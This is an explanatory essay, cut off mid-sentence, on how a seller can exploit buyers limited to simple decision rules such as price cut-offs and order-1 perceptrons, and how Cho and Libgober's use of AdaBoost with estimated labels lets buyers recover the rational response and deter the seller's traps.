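The seller splits the price into components, such as the items, tax and service fees on a bill for a stereo. The buyer pays the total but may learn something about the state from how it is divided. To decide whether to buy, the buyer uses a set of perceptrons, simple computing units that Rubinstein takes from Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Each perceptron computes a number from some of the components. The buyer adds up these numbers and buys if the sum is below a threshold.

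The order of a perceptron is the number of components it reads. Some buyers can use only perceptrons of order 1, while others can also use order 2. Rubinstein puts no limit on how many perceptrons a buyer has or on how complicated each function is. All the order-1 perceptrons that read the same component add up to a single function of that component, so with two components every rule available to an order-1 buyer has the form

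$$\text{buy if } f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)<\alpha,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two parts of the price, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ can be any functions at all.

Take $p=4.95$ and $q=1.80$. In state H, the seller always offers $(p,p)$, which adds up to 9.9. In state L, it usually offers $(q,q)$, which adds up to 3.6, but occasionally offers $(p,q)$ or $(q,p)$, each with the same probability. Both of these add up to 6.75 for a good worth 4, so they are the traps. A rational buyer accepts when the two parts are equal and refuses when they differ. To do this with perceptrons of order 1, a buyer would need functions that satisfy four inequalities:

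$$\begin{aligned}
f_1(p)+f_2(p)&<\alpha, & f_1(q)+f_2(q)&<\alpha,\\
f_1(p)+f_2(q)&\ge\alpha, & f_1(q)+f_2(p)&\ge\alpha.
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the two inequalities in the top row gives $f_1(p)+f_1(q)+f_2(p)+f_2(q)<2\alpha$. Adding the two in the bottom row shows that the same sum is at least $2\alpha$, so no functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ can satisfy all four inequalities.

A single perceptron of order 2 solves the problem. It computes $(x_1-x_2)^2$, which is 0 for both good offers and about 9.9 for both traps, so the buyer can accept whenever the result is below 1. This expands to $x_1^2+x_2^2-2x_1x_2$. An order-1 buyer can compute the two squares but not the product, which requires reading both components together. For the same reason, an order-1 buyer can check whether the total price is below some figure but, if every price is possible, cannot check whether the total equals that figure.

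There are 16 ways to accept or refuse four offers, and an order-1 buyer can produce 14 of them, all except the rational response and its exact opposite. One of these 14 makes the seller's task harder than it was with cut-offs, because the buyer accepts both good offers and refuses one of the two traps. For example, a buyer with $f_1(p)=f_2(q)=2$, $f_1(q)=f_2(p)=-3$ and $\alpha=0$ refuses only $(p,q)$.

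Rubinstein allows for this by requiring that a single trap offer cost more than the good offer in state H yields. In the running example, traps in 5% of L periods would no longer be enough. Each trap offer would cost the buyer 0.034 per period on average, less than the 0.05 available at 9.9, so the 60 less capable buyers would accept that loss. The seller has to use traps in more than 7.3% of L periods. At 8%, the 60 accept only $(q,q)$, the 40 who can use order 2 also accept $(p,p)$, and the seller earns 243.6. As the discounts and the traps shrink, profit approaches 280, as it did with cut-offs.

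Buyers who can combine two components may still fail when there are more. Suppose each of $K$ components can be high or low. By the same adding-up argument, a buyer who can combine at most $K-1$ of them cannot accept exactly those offers with an even number of low components. The seller can exploit this limit only if some policy makes that rule the buyer's rational response and the buyer's best available substitute benefits the seller. For instance, a buyer with one cut-off and three prices cannot buy only at 7, but the seller gains nothing from that.

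### What a richer class costs

Learning theorists measure the richness of a class by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of messages for which the rules in the class can produce every possible combination of responses. With one cut-off, the VC dimension is 2, because a buyer can produce all four combinations of responses to any two prices but only six of the eight combinations for three prices. With $k$ cut-offs, it is $k+1$.

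A class of decision rules can have infinite VC dimension and still leave the receiver open to manipulation. Order-1 perceptrons have infinite VC dimension if the components can take any value, because $f_1$ can attach whatever response the buyer wants to each offer in any list of offers whose first components all differ. Yet the same class fails on the four offers above. A high VC dimension means that the class can produce every pattern of responses on *some* large set of messages, but a receiver facing a strategic sender needs it to do so on whichever set the sender chooses.

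VC dimension is more useful as a guide to how much data the receiver needs. By a standard result in learning theory, the number of examples needed to guarantee that a fitted rule does nearly as well as the best rule in its class grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. The VC dimension is 2 with one cut-off, 7 with six and 201 with 200, so the guarantee takes about a hundred times as much data with 200 cut-offs as with one. If the VC dimension is infinite, no amount of data gives this guarantee. Rubinstein's order-1 buyers can use their enormous class because they know the seller's policy. A buyer who had to learn from past sales would need to restrict the functions in some way.

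The guarantee covers the worst case, but the result is similar in the trap market. A single trap price turns up about once in 40 periods. If there are instead 100 traps with the same combined frequency, each turns up about once in 4,000 periods, and the buyer needs nearly 21,000 periods on average to see them all. Until then, even a buyer with 200 cut-offs has no evidence to distinguish an unseen trap from the good prices on either side of it.

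Rich classes also tend to overfit, treating accidents in the data as lasting patterns. In the earlier case, the seller charges 6 in every L period and in three quarters of H periods, so buying at 6 is worthwhile on average. But after only five sales, the average result has a 29% chance of being negative. In that case, a buyer who judged every price separately would refuse a good offer. If the seller used ten neighbouring prices in the same way, a buyer who judged them together would have 50 sales to learn from, and the chance of this mistake would be about 8%.

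A coarse rule forces the buyer to pool evidence in this way, which helps as long as similar prices mean similar things, but the trap works by making their meanings differ.

People may therefore choose simple rules even when they could use finer ones. Al-Najjar and Pai (2014), in *Coarse decision making and overfitting*, model decision makers who do this to protect against overfitting. How coarse a rule they choose depends mainly on how much data they have, and they may choose a coarser one when the stakes are higher. Rubinstein's buyers might also differ for this reason. If two buyers had equal ability but one had a longer record of past sales, that buyer could use two cut-offs while the other used only one.

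Al-Najjar and Pai, however, study a single decision maker whose data do not depend on anyone's strategy. Giving up the finer rules is a sensible precaution in that setting, but in the seller's market it can create the weakness that the trap depends on. If buyers simplify more when the stakes rise, they may be easiest to exclude in the markets where the seller has most to gain. This last point is an extrapolation, since neither paper studies the two effects together.

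The remaining objection to rich classes is the computation they need, and its strength depends on the kind of message. The objection is weak for a single price, because a program can sort the past prices, go through them once, and keep track of the best result for each number of cut-offs used so far. This is manageable even for hundreds of cut-offs. Offers with many parts are much harder to compute with. If an offer has 20 components that can each take ten values, an order-1 buyer has to fit 200 numbers, one for each value of each component. Tables for every pair of components contain 19,000 numbers, and tables for every group of five contain about 1.55 billion.

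According to Cho and Libgober, coarse classes of decision rules have good statistical properties but lead to poor behaviour, while the reverse is true of rich classes. To avoid this trade-off, they fit many single cut-offs and combine the results by vote.

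## How can combining weak rules restore the rational decision?

Three of the rules available to a buyer limited to one cut-off are each wrong at exactly one of the seller's prices. "Buy below 5" wrongly rejects 9.9, "buy above 8" wrongly rejects 3.6, and "always buy" wrongly accepts 7. At every price, two of the three rules are right, so a buyer who followed the majority would buy at 3.6 and 9.9 and refuse 7. This is the rational response, and no single cut-off can produce it.

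With three prices, it is easy to see which rules to combine. Cho and Libgober want a procedure that finds a good combination whatever prices the seller uses, and that only requires fitting one cut-off at a time. They use boosting, a machine learning method that fits a simple rule, puts more weight on the prices that the rule got wrong, fits another rule, and so on. It then combines the rules in a weighted vote, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

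### When simple rules are good enough to combine

Boosting works if the class of rules has a property called weak learnability. Suppose every message has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and a right action. Someone who tosses a coin at each message is right on half the weight on average. A class is weakly learnable if, whatever the weights and whatever the right actions, some rule in the class beats the coin by a fixed margin. With two actions, this means that there is a number $\rho>0$ such that, for all weights $d$ and all labels $y$,

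$$\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \sum_{p} d(p)\,\bigl(\mathbf 1[h(p)=y(p)]-\mathbf 1[h(p)\neq y(p)]\bigr)\ \ge\ \rho .$$

The sum is the rule's score, which is the total weight where the rule is right minus the total weight where it is wrong. Random guessing scores 0 on average, and a perfect rule scores 1. A rule with score $\rho$ has an error of $(1-\rho)/2$.

*Machine Learning for Strategic Inference* reverses the two terms in its definition for two actions, which would require the best rule to be wrong more often than right. This is only a slip, since the proofs use the correct version and a companion paper, *Iterative Weak Learnability and Multi-Class AdaBoost* (Cho and Libgober, 2021), gives the definition with the right sign. Cho and Libgober do not seem to have revised the original paper. The page *Jonathan Libgober* on RePEc, an index of economics research, lists it only as a 2021 working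 paper. Their 2025 article in the *Journal of Economic Theory* is a different paper.

Proposition 5.6 in the working paper shows that single cut-offs are weakly learnable when there are finitely many messages. "Always buy" and "never buy" disagree at every price, so one of them must be right on at least half the weight. That rule does at least as well as a coin flip but may not beat it, because both rules score 0 when good and bad prices carry equal weight. A cut-off helps because it lets the buyer treat the lowest price separately. The buyer can take the right action at that price and, at all the others, whichever single action is right on at least half of the remaining weight. If the lowest price has weight $w$, this rule scores at least $w$.

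This argument has a gap, because $w$ could be tiny and the margin has to be the same for all weights. Cho and Libgober close the gap with a proof by contradiction. If the margin could get arbitrarily close to zero, there would be some limiting set of weights at which no rule beat the coin. But a rule that ignores the prices with zero weight in the limit and separates the lowest remaining price from the others does beat the coin. The proof also covers offers with several parts, because a straight boundary can always separate some extreme offer from the rest.

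For a single price, a margin of $\rho=1/G$ always works, where $G$ is the number of prices the seller uses. At least one of these prices has a weight of $1/G$ or more. Consider two rules, one with a cut-off just below that price and the other with a cut-off just above it, both with the same action on the low side. The rules differ only at that price, so their scores differ by at least $2/G$, and at least one score is $1/G$ or more away from zero. If that score is negative, reversing the rule makes it positive. For the seller's three prices the margin is $1/3$, and it can't be larger, because with equal weights the best rules are right at two prices and wrong at one.

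The calculation depends on being able to reverse a rule. Suppose a designer thinks a low price is always better than a high one, and so allows only rules of the form "buy below some price". If 7 and 9.9 each have half the weight, every such rule scores 0 or less, so the class is not weakly learnable. Voting would not help, because a weighted vote of these rules also buys only below some price. Although "buy above 8" looks like bad advice for a shopper, the buyer needs a rule like it to refuse 7 and still accept 9.9.

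### AdaBoost step by step

Freund and Schapire introduced the first practical boosting algorithm in 1997, according to *Cost-sensitive Multi-class AdaBoost for Understanding Driving Behavior with Telematics* (2020). The name AdaBoost, short for adaptive boosting, now covers a family of such algorithms. Cho and Libgober use the standard version for two actions. In practice, the algorithm must estimate the right action $y(p)$ at each price from past sales, but suppose for now that it knows it. Write $+1$ for buying and $-1$ for not buying. The algorithm then works as follows:

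1. Give each of the $G$ prices the same weight, $d_1(p)=1/G$.
2. In round $k$, fit the rule $h_k$ that has the smallest weighted error under the current weights, $\epsilon_k=\sum_p d_k(p)\,\mathbf 1[h_k(p)\neq y(p)]$. If the error is zero, stop and use that rule alone.
3. Give the rule a vote of $\alpha_k=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\epsilon_k}{\epsilon_k}$.
4. Raise the weight of the prices at which the rule was wrong and lower the weight of the others:

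$$d_{k+1}(p)=\frac{d_k(p)\,e^{-\alpha_k\,y(p)\,h_k(p)}}{Z_k},$$

where $Z_k$ is the number that makes the new weights add up to 1.

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. After $K$ rounds, add up the votes, $F_K(p)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k h_k(p)$, and buy if the total is positive.

A rule that is no better than a coin flip has an error of $1/2$ and gets a vote of zero. A rule with an error of $1/10$ gets a vote of about 1.10, and the vote grows without limit as the error approaches zero.

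The new weights stop the algorithm from picking the same rule twice in a row. After step 4, the prices at which the last rule was wrong have exactly half of the total weight, so that rule is now no better than a coin flip. Weak learnability guarantees that some other rule does better than a coin flip under the new weights.

### The seller's three prices

In the trap market, the right actions are to buy at 3.6, refuse 7 and buy at 9.9. With equal weights on the three prices, the rules "buy below 5", "buy above 8" and "always buy" all have an error of $1/3$. Suppose the algorithm breaks ties in that order.

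| Round | Weights on 3.6, 7 and 9.9 | Rule fitted | Error | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Buy below 5 | 1/3 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | Buy above 8 | 1/4 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | Always buy | 1/6 | 0.805 |

"Buy below 5" is wrong only at 9.9, so the weight on 9.9 rises to $1/2$ for the second round. In that round, "buy above 8" is wrong only at 3.6, which has a weight of $1/4$. ("Always buy" would do equally well.) The weight on 3.6 then rises to $1/2$. By the third round, the weight on 7 is only $1/6$, so the best rule is "always buy", which is wrong only at 7.

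| Price | Buy below 5 | Buy above 8 | Always buy | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | +0.347 | −0.549 | +0.805 | +0.602 | Buy |
| 7 | −0.347 | −0.549 | +0.805 | −0.091 | Refuse |
| 9.9 | −0.347 | +0.549 | +0.805 | +1.007 | Buy |

Three rounds are enough to recover the rational response. A different way of breaking ties would change the order of the three rules, but not the errors or the final decisions. The vote at 7 is close because "always buy" has the largest vote, and the other two rules together only just outweigh it. If the algorithm continues, it picks the same three rules again in the same order. The decisions stay correct, and after six rounds the totals are +1.28, −0.80 and +1.77.

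The algorithm starts with equal weights on the prices, so 7 gets a third of the weight in the first round even though the seller charges it in only 2.5% of periods. If the algorithm instead started with the actual frequencies of the prices, it would pick "always buy" first, with an error of 2.5% and a vote of 1.83, and the other rules wouldn't outvote it at 7 until the sixth round. Even then, the seller can't protect the trap by making it rare, provided that it has appeared in the data and the buyer has judged it correctly.

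### How quickly the mistakes disappear

Because of weak learnability, the algorithm's mistakes disappear at an exponential rate. If the final vote is wrong at price $p$, then $y(p)F_K(p)$ is zero or negative, so $e^{-y(p)F_K(p)}$ is at least 1. The share of prices at which the vote is wrong can therefore be no larger than the average of $e^{-y(p)F_K(p)}$ over all prices. Working back through the reweighting formula shows that this average equals $Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_K$. The vote in step 3 is the one that makes $Z_k$ as small as possible, namely $2\sqrt{\epsilon_k(1-\epsilon_k)}$. Since weak learnability keeps each error at or below $(1-\rho)/2$,

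$$\frac1G\sum_p \mathbf 1[\text{wrong at }p]\ \le\ \prod_{k=1}^{K}2\sqrt{\epsilon_k(1-\epsilon_k)}\ \le\ (1-\rho^2)^{K/2}\ \le\ e^{-\rho^2K/2}.$$

A single mistake among $G$ prices is a share of $1/G$, so once the bound falls below $1/G$ there can be no mistakes. With three prices and $\rho=1/3$, the bound guarantees this after 19 rounds. The bound is conservative, since the answers were already right in the third round.

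The right response to the seven-price policy that defeats buyers with two cut-offs needs six cut-offs, and the margin against this policy falls to $1/7$. AdaBoost is guaranteed to find that response within 189 rounds. An equal vote among just seven hand-picked rules would also produce it, with one rule for each of the six cut-offs, alternating between "buy below" and "buy above", plus an "always buy" rule.

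This solves the earlier problem that a seller can always defeat a fixed number of cut-offs. A vote among $K$ single cut-offs can change its decision at most $K$ times as the price rises, so a buyer who always stopped after three rounds could not follow the seven-price policy. But the algorithm can keep adding rules as long as it finds mistakes, so the designer does not have to guess how complicated the seller's policy will be.

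More prices do require more rounds. With $G$ prices and a margin of $1/G$, the guarantee requires roughly $2G^2\ln G$ rounds, or about 92,000 for 100 prices. Prairie (2026), in *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes*, gives a boosting algorithm that needs fewer fits. Their number depends on the accuracy required but not on the margin, which instead affects how large a batch of additional examples the algorithm needs. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Mathiasen (2024), in *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning*, prove that splitting the data into five equal parts, running AdaBoost on each and taking a majority vote makes optimal use of the data. Neither paper is about a strategic sender, but in the algorithm game the seller's prices do come from a fixed distribution once the seller has committed to a policy.

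### How the seller responds

The buyer wants both to answer the trap policy correctly and to give the seller no reason to use it. Cho and Libgober's argument relies on a standard from learning theory called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. An algorithm meets this standard in their game if, for every strategy of the sender, the probability that the algorithm's action differs from the rational response eventually falls below any chosen level.

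Proposition 5.2 applies AdaBoost to show that such an algorithm exists when the receiver knows the right action for each message. Proposition 5.1 gives the consequence for the sender. If the algorithm learns the rational response to every strategy $\sigma$, then in the long run the sender earns

$$\mathcal U(\sigma)=\mathbf E\bigl[u\bigl(\theta,p,y^R(\sigma,p)\bigr)\bigr],$$

which is exactly what $\sigma$ would earn against a rational receiver. The sender therefore does best with the strategy that is best against rational receivers, written $\sigma^R$. The receiver can't improve on the rational response to $\sigma^R$ either, so neither side gains by changing its choice alone, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

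In the market, $\sigma^R$ is the simple policy of selling only in state L, which is honest in the sense that the price reveals the state. It earns almost 200. If the 60 limited buyers all use boosting, the trap policy and the seven-price policy each earn only 141. The trap policy would earn the same if those buyers all had a second cut-off instead.

Under the honest policy, "buy below 5" makes no mistakes, so AdaBoost stops in its first round and never combines rules. Its ability to combine them matters only because it deters the sender from manipulating the messages, just as an unused second cut-off would.

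The seller gives up the trap only if most buyers, though not all, have this ability. At prices of 3.6, 7 and 9.9, the trap earns more than the honest policy as long as no more than 76 buyers respond rationally. Since 40 already do, 37 of the other 60 would have to switch to boosting before the honest policy became better. With discounts close to zero, 50 of those 60 would have to switch. Cho and Libgober avoid this complication because every limited buyer in their version of the market uses the same algorithm.

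Once enough buyers have switched, the seller returns to the honest policy, which leaves buyers with almost nothing. The total value of trade to buyers and seller combined also falls, from 270 per period to 200, because nobody buys in state H any more. Propositions 5.1 and 5.2 are about reaching the outcome with rational buyers, which is a poor outcome in this market.

### More than two actions

Many receivers have more than two choices. In Cho and Libgober's labour-market example, a firm sees a worker's education and chooses a wage. With more than two actions, beating a random guess is no longer enough for boosting to work. Mukherjee and Schapire (2011) showed this in *A theory of multiclass boosting* and proposed a stronger condition.

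Cho and Libgober's companion paper repeats a simple example from that work, which fits the labour market well. Suppose a firm sees two levels of education and can pay a wage of 1, 2 or 3. The right wage is 1 for the lower level and 2 for the higher, but the firm can fit only "always pay 1" and "always pay 2". However the two levels are weighted, one of these rules is right on at least half the total weight, while a random guess among three wages is right a third of the time. The class therefore beats random guessing comfortably, yet every vote between the two rules gives both workers the same wage. The third wage is never right, so including it makes random guessing worse without making the rules more useful.

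Mukherjee and Schapire's stronger condition requires the rules to do at least as well as a guesser with a small advantage over pure chance, however heavily each kind of mistake is penalized. For decisions with more than two actions, *Machine Learning for Strategic Inference* uses the boosting algorithm that goes with this condition. One drawback is that the designer must work out the size of the advantage in advance, whereas AdaBoost adjusts to whatever errors the rules make.

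The companion paper avoids this requirement by using a different condition. The class must beat random guessing not only among all the actions but also within every subset of two or more. The firm's two rules fail because, between wages 1 and 2, they can only match a random guess, which is right half the time. Single cut-offs pass, as long as the designer lets them assign any two actions to the two sides. The algorithm runs a series of boosting rounds, discards at least one poorly performing action at each message, and starts again with the rest. Cho and Libgober note that this resembles Tversky's *Elimination by Aspects*, a 1972 theory of how people choose by ruling options out.

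### Rules that read one part of an offer at a time

Voting can't restore the rational decision for every class of rules. When the seller splits its price into two parts, the buyer should accept $(4.95, 4.95)$ and $(1.80, 1.80)$ and refuse $(4.95, 1.80)$ and $(1.80, 4.95)$. Suppose each simple rule depends on only one of the parts. "Buy if the first part is 1.80" correctly accepts $(1.80, 1.80)$ and refuses $(4.95, 1.80)$, but it is wrong about the other two offers. There are six such rules, including "always buy" and "never buy", and each is right on exactly two of the four offers.

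With equal weights, then, every rule has an error of $1/2$. AdaBoost gives the first rule a vote of zero and leaves the weights unchanged, so it never makes progress. No other choice of votes would work either, because a sum of votes from rules that each read one part has the form $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$. Rubinstein's order-1 buyers can compute only sums of this form, and they cannot separate these four offers.

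The same reasoning shows why any method based on voting needs weak learnability. Suppose a weighted vote, with the rules' votes adding up to 1, is right at every message by a margin of at least $m$. Then the average margin is also at least $m$, however the messages are weighted. That average margin is an average of the individual rules' scores, so at least one rule must score $m$ or more. Therefore, if every rule scores zero under some weighting of the messages, no vote among them can be right at every message.

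Cho and Libgober's own class avoids this problem because a single cut-off for offers with several parts is a half-plane, which compares a weighted sum of the parts with a threshold. Such a rule can be right on three of the four offers. For example, "buy if the total is below 5" is wrong only about $(4.95, 4.95)$.

After that rule, AdaBoost could choose "buy if the total is above 8", which is wrong only about $(1.80, 1.80)$. In the third round, it could choose "refuse if the first part exceeds the second by more than 2", which is wrong only about $(1.80, 4.95)$. The three rules have errors of $1/4$, $1/6$ and $1/10$, and votes of 0.549, 0.805 and 1.099. The votes add up to +1.355 for $(4.95, 4.95)$, +0.843 for $(1.80, 1.80)$, −2.453 for $(4.95, 1.80)$ and −0.255 for $(1.80, 4.95)$, so all four decisions are correct after three rounds.

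Half-planes can also handle the harder offers with $K$ parts, where the buyer should accept only those with an even number of low parts. A buyer who could combine any $K-1$ parts in any way would fail on these offers. But if all the low parts are the same amount and all the high parts are the same amount, the buyer can tell from the total price how many parts are low. The right action then alternates as the total rises, and an equal vote among at most $K+1$ cut-offs on the total, or 21 for an offer with 20 parts, reproduces that action.

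This matters for software because many boosting programs use "decision stumps", rules that compare one feature of the data with one threshold. A buyer who gave such a program the separate items on a bill would be exposed to the four-offer scheme, however many stumps the program combined. Adding the total as one more feature would fix this example. Half-planes are a more general solution, but finding the best one becomes very hard as the number of parts grows. Cho and Libgober avoid this difficulty by treating the fitting step as a black box that always works.

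### Would a lookup table do as well?

To compute the errors in step 2, AdaBoost requires the right action, or an estimate of it, at every price so far. The buyer could store those actions (buy at 3.6, refuse at 7, buy at 9.9) and look them up. It therefore seems pointless to fit a series of inaccurate rules to them and then combine the rules to get the same actions back.

I think this objection is right within the formal model. Because the seller uses finitely many prices and the data are unlimited, a lookup table would eventually contain the right action at each price. It would therefore meet the condition in Proposition 5.1, as AdaBoost does, and deter the seller equally well.

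Cho and Libgober rule the table out by assumption. Their designer has software that can find the best rule in a fixed class, and they ask what must be added to it to reach the rational decision. According to a talk abstract for the same project, from the University of Melbourne's *Australasian Microeconomic Theory Seminar*, no statistical algorithm can approximate the rational benchmark if the baseline classifiers are taken as given. Their paper shows that the designer only needs to change the weights between fits and add up the votes.

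This limit on what the receiver can fit differs from the one in Rubinstein's model, where buyers learn only which side of their cut-off a price is on. A buyer who could apply both "buy below 5" and "buy above 8" to the same price and count the votes would already be using two cut-offs. Boosting therefore does not show how a person with Rubinstein's limitation could avoid manipulation. It helps a person who can hand the decision to a program, but such a program could usually store a table too.

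A better reason for preferring boosting is that a table has no entries for prices that have not yet occurred. Suppose the seller spreads its trap evenly over the 100 prices from 6.51 to 7.50, still charging one of them in 2.5% of periods. After 400 periods, the buyer has seen about ten trap prices, so at least 90 of them are missing from the table. With boosted rules whose cut-offs lie halfway between good and bad prices, the buyer would refuse all 100. A buyer using the table could refuse every price missing from it, but would then also turn down good prices that had not yet occurred.

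Theorem 4.1 of the companion paper gives some theoretical support for this advantage. It bounds the algorithm's error on new data by its error on the sample plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the extra term. The bound applies to the average error over prices drawn from the same distribution as the sample, so it does not guarantee the right answer at any particular new price. A seller could still make a rare bad offer at a price between two good ones, and boosted rules would accept it until it appeared in the data. The case for boosting over a table is therefore strongest when there are too many possible messages to learn one by one and the same action is usually right for neighbouring messages.

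## What if the right answers are noisy or the messages too many?

Boosting starts from a list of prices, each labeled with the right action, but buyers never see such a list. In the earlier example, where the seller charges 6 in every L period and in three quarters of H periods, buying at 6 gains 0.57 on average but loses 2 in four out of seven cases. A buyer who labeled each past sale good or bad and followed the majority would refuse to buy at 6, even though buying is better on average.

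The trap policy avoids this difficulty because the seller charges each price in only one state. Every purchase at 7 loses exactly 3, so one observation is enough to learn the right answer at that price. But the seller is free to charge the same price in both states, which makes the labels noisy.

### Estimating the right action

Cho and Libgober have the algorithm add up what buying would have gained or lost at each price so far, compared with refusing:

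$$\hat y_t(p)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } \sum_{s<t,\;p_s=p}\bigl[v(\theta_s,p,\text{buy})-v(\theta_s,p,\text{refuse})\bigr]\ge 0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

AdaBoost then runs with these estimates in place of the true labels. It uses only the sign of each total, so the designer does not have to know the prior or the values 10 and 4. But the total must reflect the size of each gain and loss, because counting good and bad purchases gives the wrong answer at 6.

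Cho and Libgober require the estimate to be right eventually and also to have a large-deviation property, which means that the probability of a wrong label falls exponentially, roughly like $e^{-\lambda t}$ for some $\lambda>0$. (The inequality in their formal definition is reversed, so even an estimate that never improved would satisfy it, but the surrounding text makes the meaning clear.) Averages of independent outcomes have this property as long as the true average gain is not zero.

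Proposition 5.10 combines the two sources of error. Either some label is still wrong, or the labels are right but the vote does not yet match them. Both probabilities fall exponentially, so their sum does too, at a rate that depends on the number of prices $G$. By Proposition 5.3, the algorithm learns the rational response to every policy, so the honest policy is again the seller's best reply.

Both propositions assume that the rational response is a strict best response, meaning one action is better than the other at every price the seller uses. If the seller charges 6 in every L period and in exactly half of H periods, the good is worth 6 on average at that price. The running total then drifts above and below zero forever, so the label never settles. The buyer does equally well on average with either action, but the seller may care a great deal which one the buyer chooses.

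### Prices that are almost fair

Near-ties are also a problem, because the buyer needs a long record to tell a small gain from a small loss. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded outcomes is likely to stray from its true value. With values of 4 or 10 and a true average gain or loss of $g$, the probability that $n$ sales point the wrong way is at most $e^{-2ng^2/36}$. To get this below 5%, the buyer needs

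$$n\ \ge\ \frac{18\ln 20}{g^2}\ \approx\ \frac{54}{g^2}.$$

That is about 54 sales if the price is 1 away from the average value, about 5,400 if it is 0.1 away and about 540,000 if it is 0.01 away. These figures illustrate the running market and are conservative, since a normal approximation gives fewer than half as many near a price of 6. But they include only sales at that one price, so if the seller charges it in 2.5% of periods, 5,400 sales take about 216,000 periods.

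Cho and Libgober state that a single rate $\lambda$ works for all the sender's strategies. It cannot work for strategies arbitrarily close to a tie, because the required record grows without limit as $g$ shrinks. Their main result still holds because their definition of learning lets the waiting time depend on the strategy. But the sender can make the wait as long as it likes by choosing a strategy close enough to a tie.

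In Lemma 6.2, they argue that the monopolist would not want to. They apply Rubinstein's bound on the seller's earnings from rational buyers to every price above 4 at which buyers at least break even on average. For example, when a price of 6 is exactly fair, the state is H in a third of the periods when the seller charges it. If all 100 buyers buy, the seller earns an average of $600-\tfrac13\times 1{,}050=250$ per period. Under the honest policy, it would earn nearly 400 in two thirds of the same periods, or about 267 on average.

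The proof assumes that everyone buys at such a price, but buyers who rely on estimates buy only about half the time when the price exactly equals the good's average value. The seller can exploit this in the running example. Suppose it charges 9.4 in every H period and in one L period out of nine, and just under 4 otherwise. When the price is 9.4, the state is H nine times out of ten, so the good is worth exactly 9.4 on average. The 40 buyers who know the policy refuse, because they want a positive gain. The 60 who use boosting with estimated labels buy about half the time, and they all buy in the same periods because they share the same data. In those periods, the seller takes in 564 and spends 405 on average. Across all periods, it earns about 222 per period, more than the 200 it could get from rational buyers, and this advantage does not fade with time.

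In the version of the market Cho and Libgober use, the buyers who rely on the algorithm are the ones who cost more than 10 to serve in state H. In this version, the same gap appears only if the informed buyers accept a price that leaves them indifferent.

If the seller charges 9.39 instead, the 60 do eventually learn to buy. But after 1,000 sales at that price, their total has the right sign only about 57% of the time. The informed 40 now buy every time, and the seller earns about 220 per period while the others remain undecided. A long-run average ignores this phase, although it might matter to a real seller.

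Whether ties matter in other games depends on what the sender wants. In the insurance example, the shipping company dislikes risk, so it strictly prefers being insured on terms that leave the insurer indifferent. Lemma 6.1 shows that the company does better by asking for a slightly smaller payout, which ensures that the insurer accepts. In the labour market, at most two neighbouring wages can tie, so the choice between them changes the worker's pay by only one step.

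Persuasion games are harder. Suppose the price is fixed at 8 and the sender is a broker who earns a commission on every sale. The broker's best strategy is to recommend the good in every H period and in half of the L periods, because recommended goods are then worth exactly 8 on average. A rational buyer who accepts when indifferent buys in 75% of periods. A buyer who relies on estimates buys in about 37.5%, because the label for "recommended" keeps changing.

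The broker could recommend the good in only 46.3% of L periods, leaving the buyer a gain of 0.1. In the long run it would then sell in 73.2% of periods, although the buyer might need 5,400 recommendations to be confident of the gain. A smaller gain would increase long-run sales but delay them. The broker therefore has no best policy, because it can always improve on one that leaves the buyer a positive gain by shrinking that gain, but it loses half its sales if the gain disappears. No result like Lemma 6.2 can ensure that this sender avoids ties.

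### More prices, slower learning

The seller can also slow the buyer down by using more prices. If the right action alternates from each price to the next and $G$ is odd, the best cut-off's guaranteed margin over a coin flip is exactly $1/G$. The bound on AdaBoost's mistakes then rules them all out once the number of rounds exceeds

$$\frac{2\ln G}{-\ln(1-1/G^2)}.$$

The table also shows the number of sales needed for 95% confidence that every label is right, if the seller uses every price equally often and the average gain or loss at each price is 1. All the figures are illustrations calculated from the two bounds.

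| Prices | Guaranteed margin | Rounds of boosting | Sales needed for the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 19 | about 220 |
| 7 | 1/7 | 189 | about 620 |
| 21 | 1/21 | about 2,700 | about 2,300 |
| 101 | 1/101 | about 94,000 | about 13,800 |

The number of rounds needed grows roughly with the square of the number of prices, while the number of sales needed grows only a little faster than the number of prices. The algorithm that Cho and Libgober describe ties the two requirements together by adding one rule per period, so 2,700 rounds take 2,700 periods. A designer could avoid this by running many rounds on the stored data between sales. Extra prices would then require more computing time, and the number of sales would limit learning.

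No amount of computing helps the buyer if prices never repeat. If the seller draws its prices from a continuous range, the buyer sees only one sale at each price, so each label depends on a single outcome. If the seller mixed the states around 6 as in the first example, the buyer would label more than half of these prices bad, even though all of them were worth accepting.

Cho and Libgober say that using more and more prices to slow the algorithm brings limited gains because the effect does not last. This is true for any finite number of prices, but with a continuous range the buyer never sees each price often enough. They therefore propose two ways of altering the data before it reaches the algorithm.

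### Grouping prices or blurring them

The simpler fix is to divide the range of prices into small intervals. The algorithm adds up the gains and losses in each interval and gives all its prices the same label. The number of labels is then finite whatever the seller does, and each label is based on more sales.

A buyer who does this can no longer tell apart two prices in the same interval. Suppose the 60 buyers use boosting with ten-cent intervals, one of which runs from 9.90 to 9.99. The seller charges 9.90 in state H and moves its trap from 7 to 9.95, still using it in 5% of L periods. Buying gains 0.05 per period at 9.90 and loses 0.149 at 9.95, so the right label for the interval is "refuse". The 40 buyers who see exact prices still accept 9.90, and the seller earns 249, as it did from the original trap. Boosting cannot separate the two prices, because every rule it combines treats them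 alike.

Narrower intervals remove this trap. If prices are in whole cents, one-cent intervals lose no information, but they don't reduce the amount of data needed either. Cho and Libgober point out that a fine enough grid separates any given set of prices in the long run, but over a fixed period the algorithm may still group too many together. A grid groups prices only by how close they are, even though close prices can differ greatly in what they mean for the buyer.

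They give an example that defeats every grid. The good can be in a good state G or a bad state B, and the seller draws prices near zero with densities

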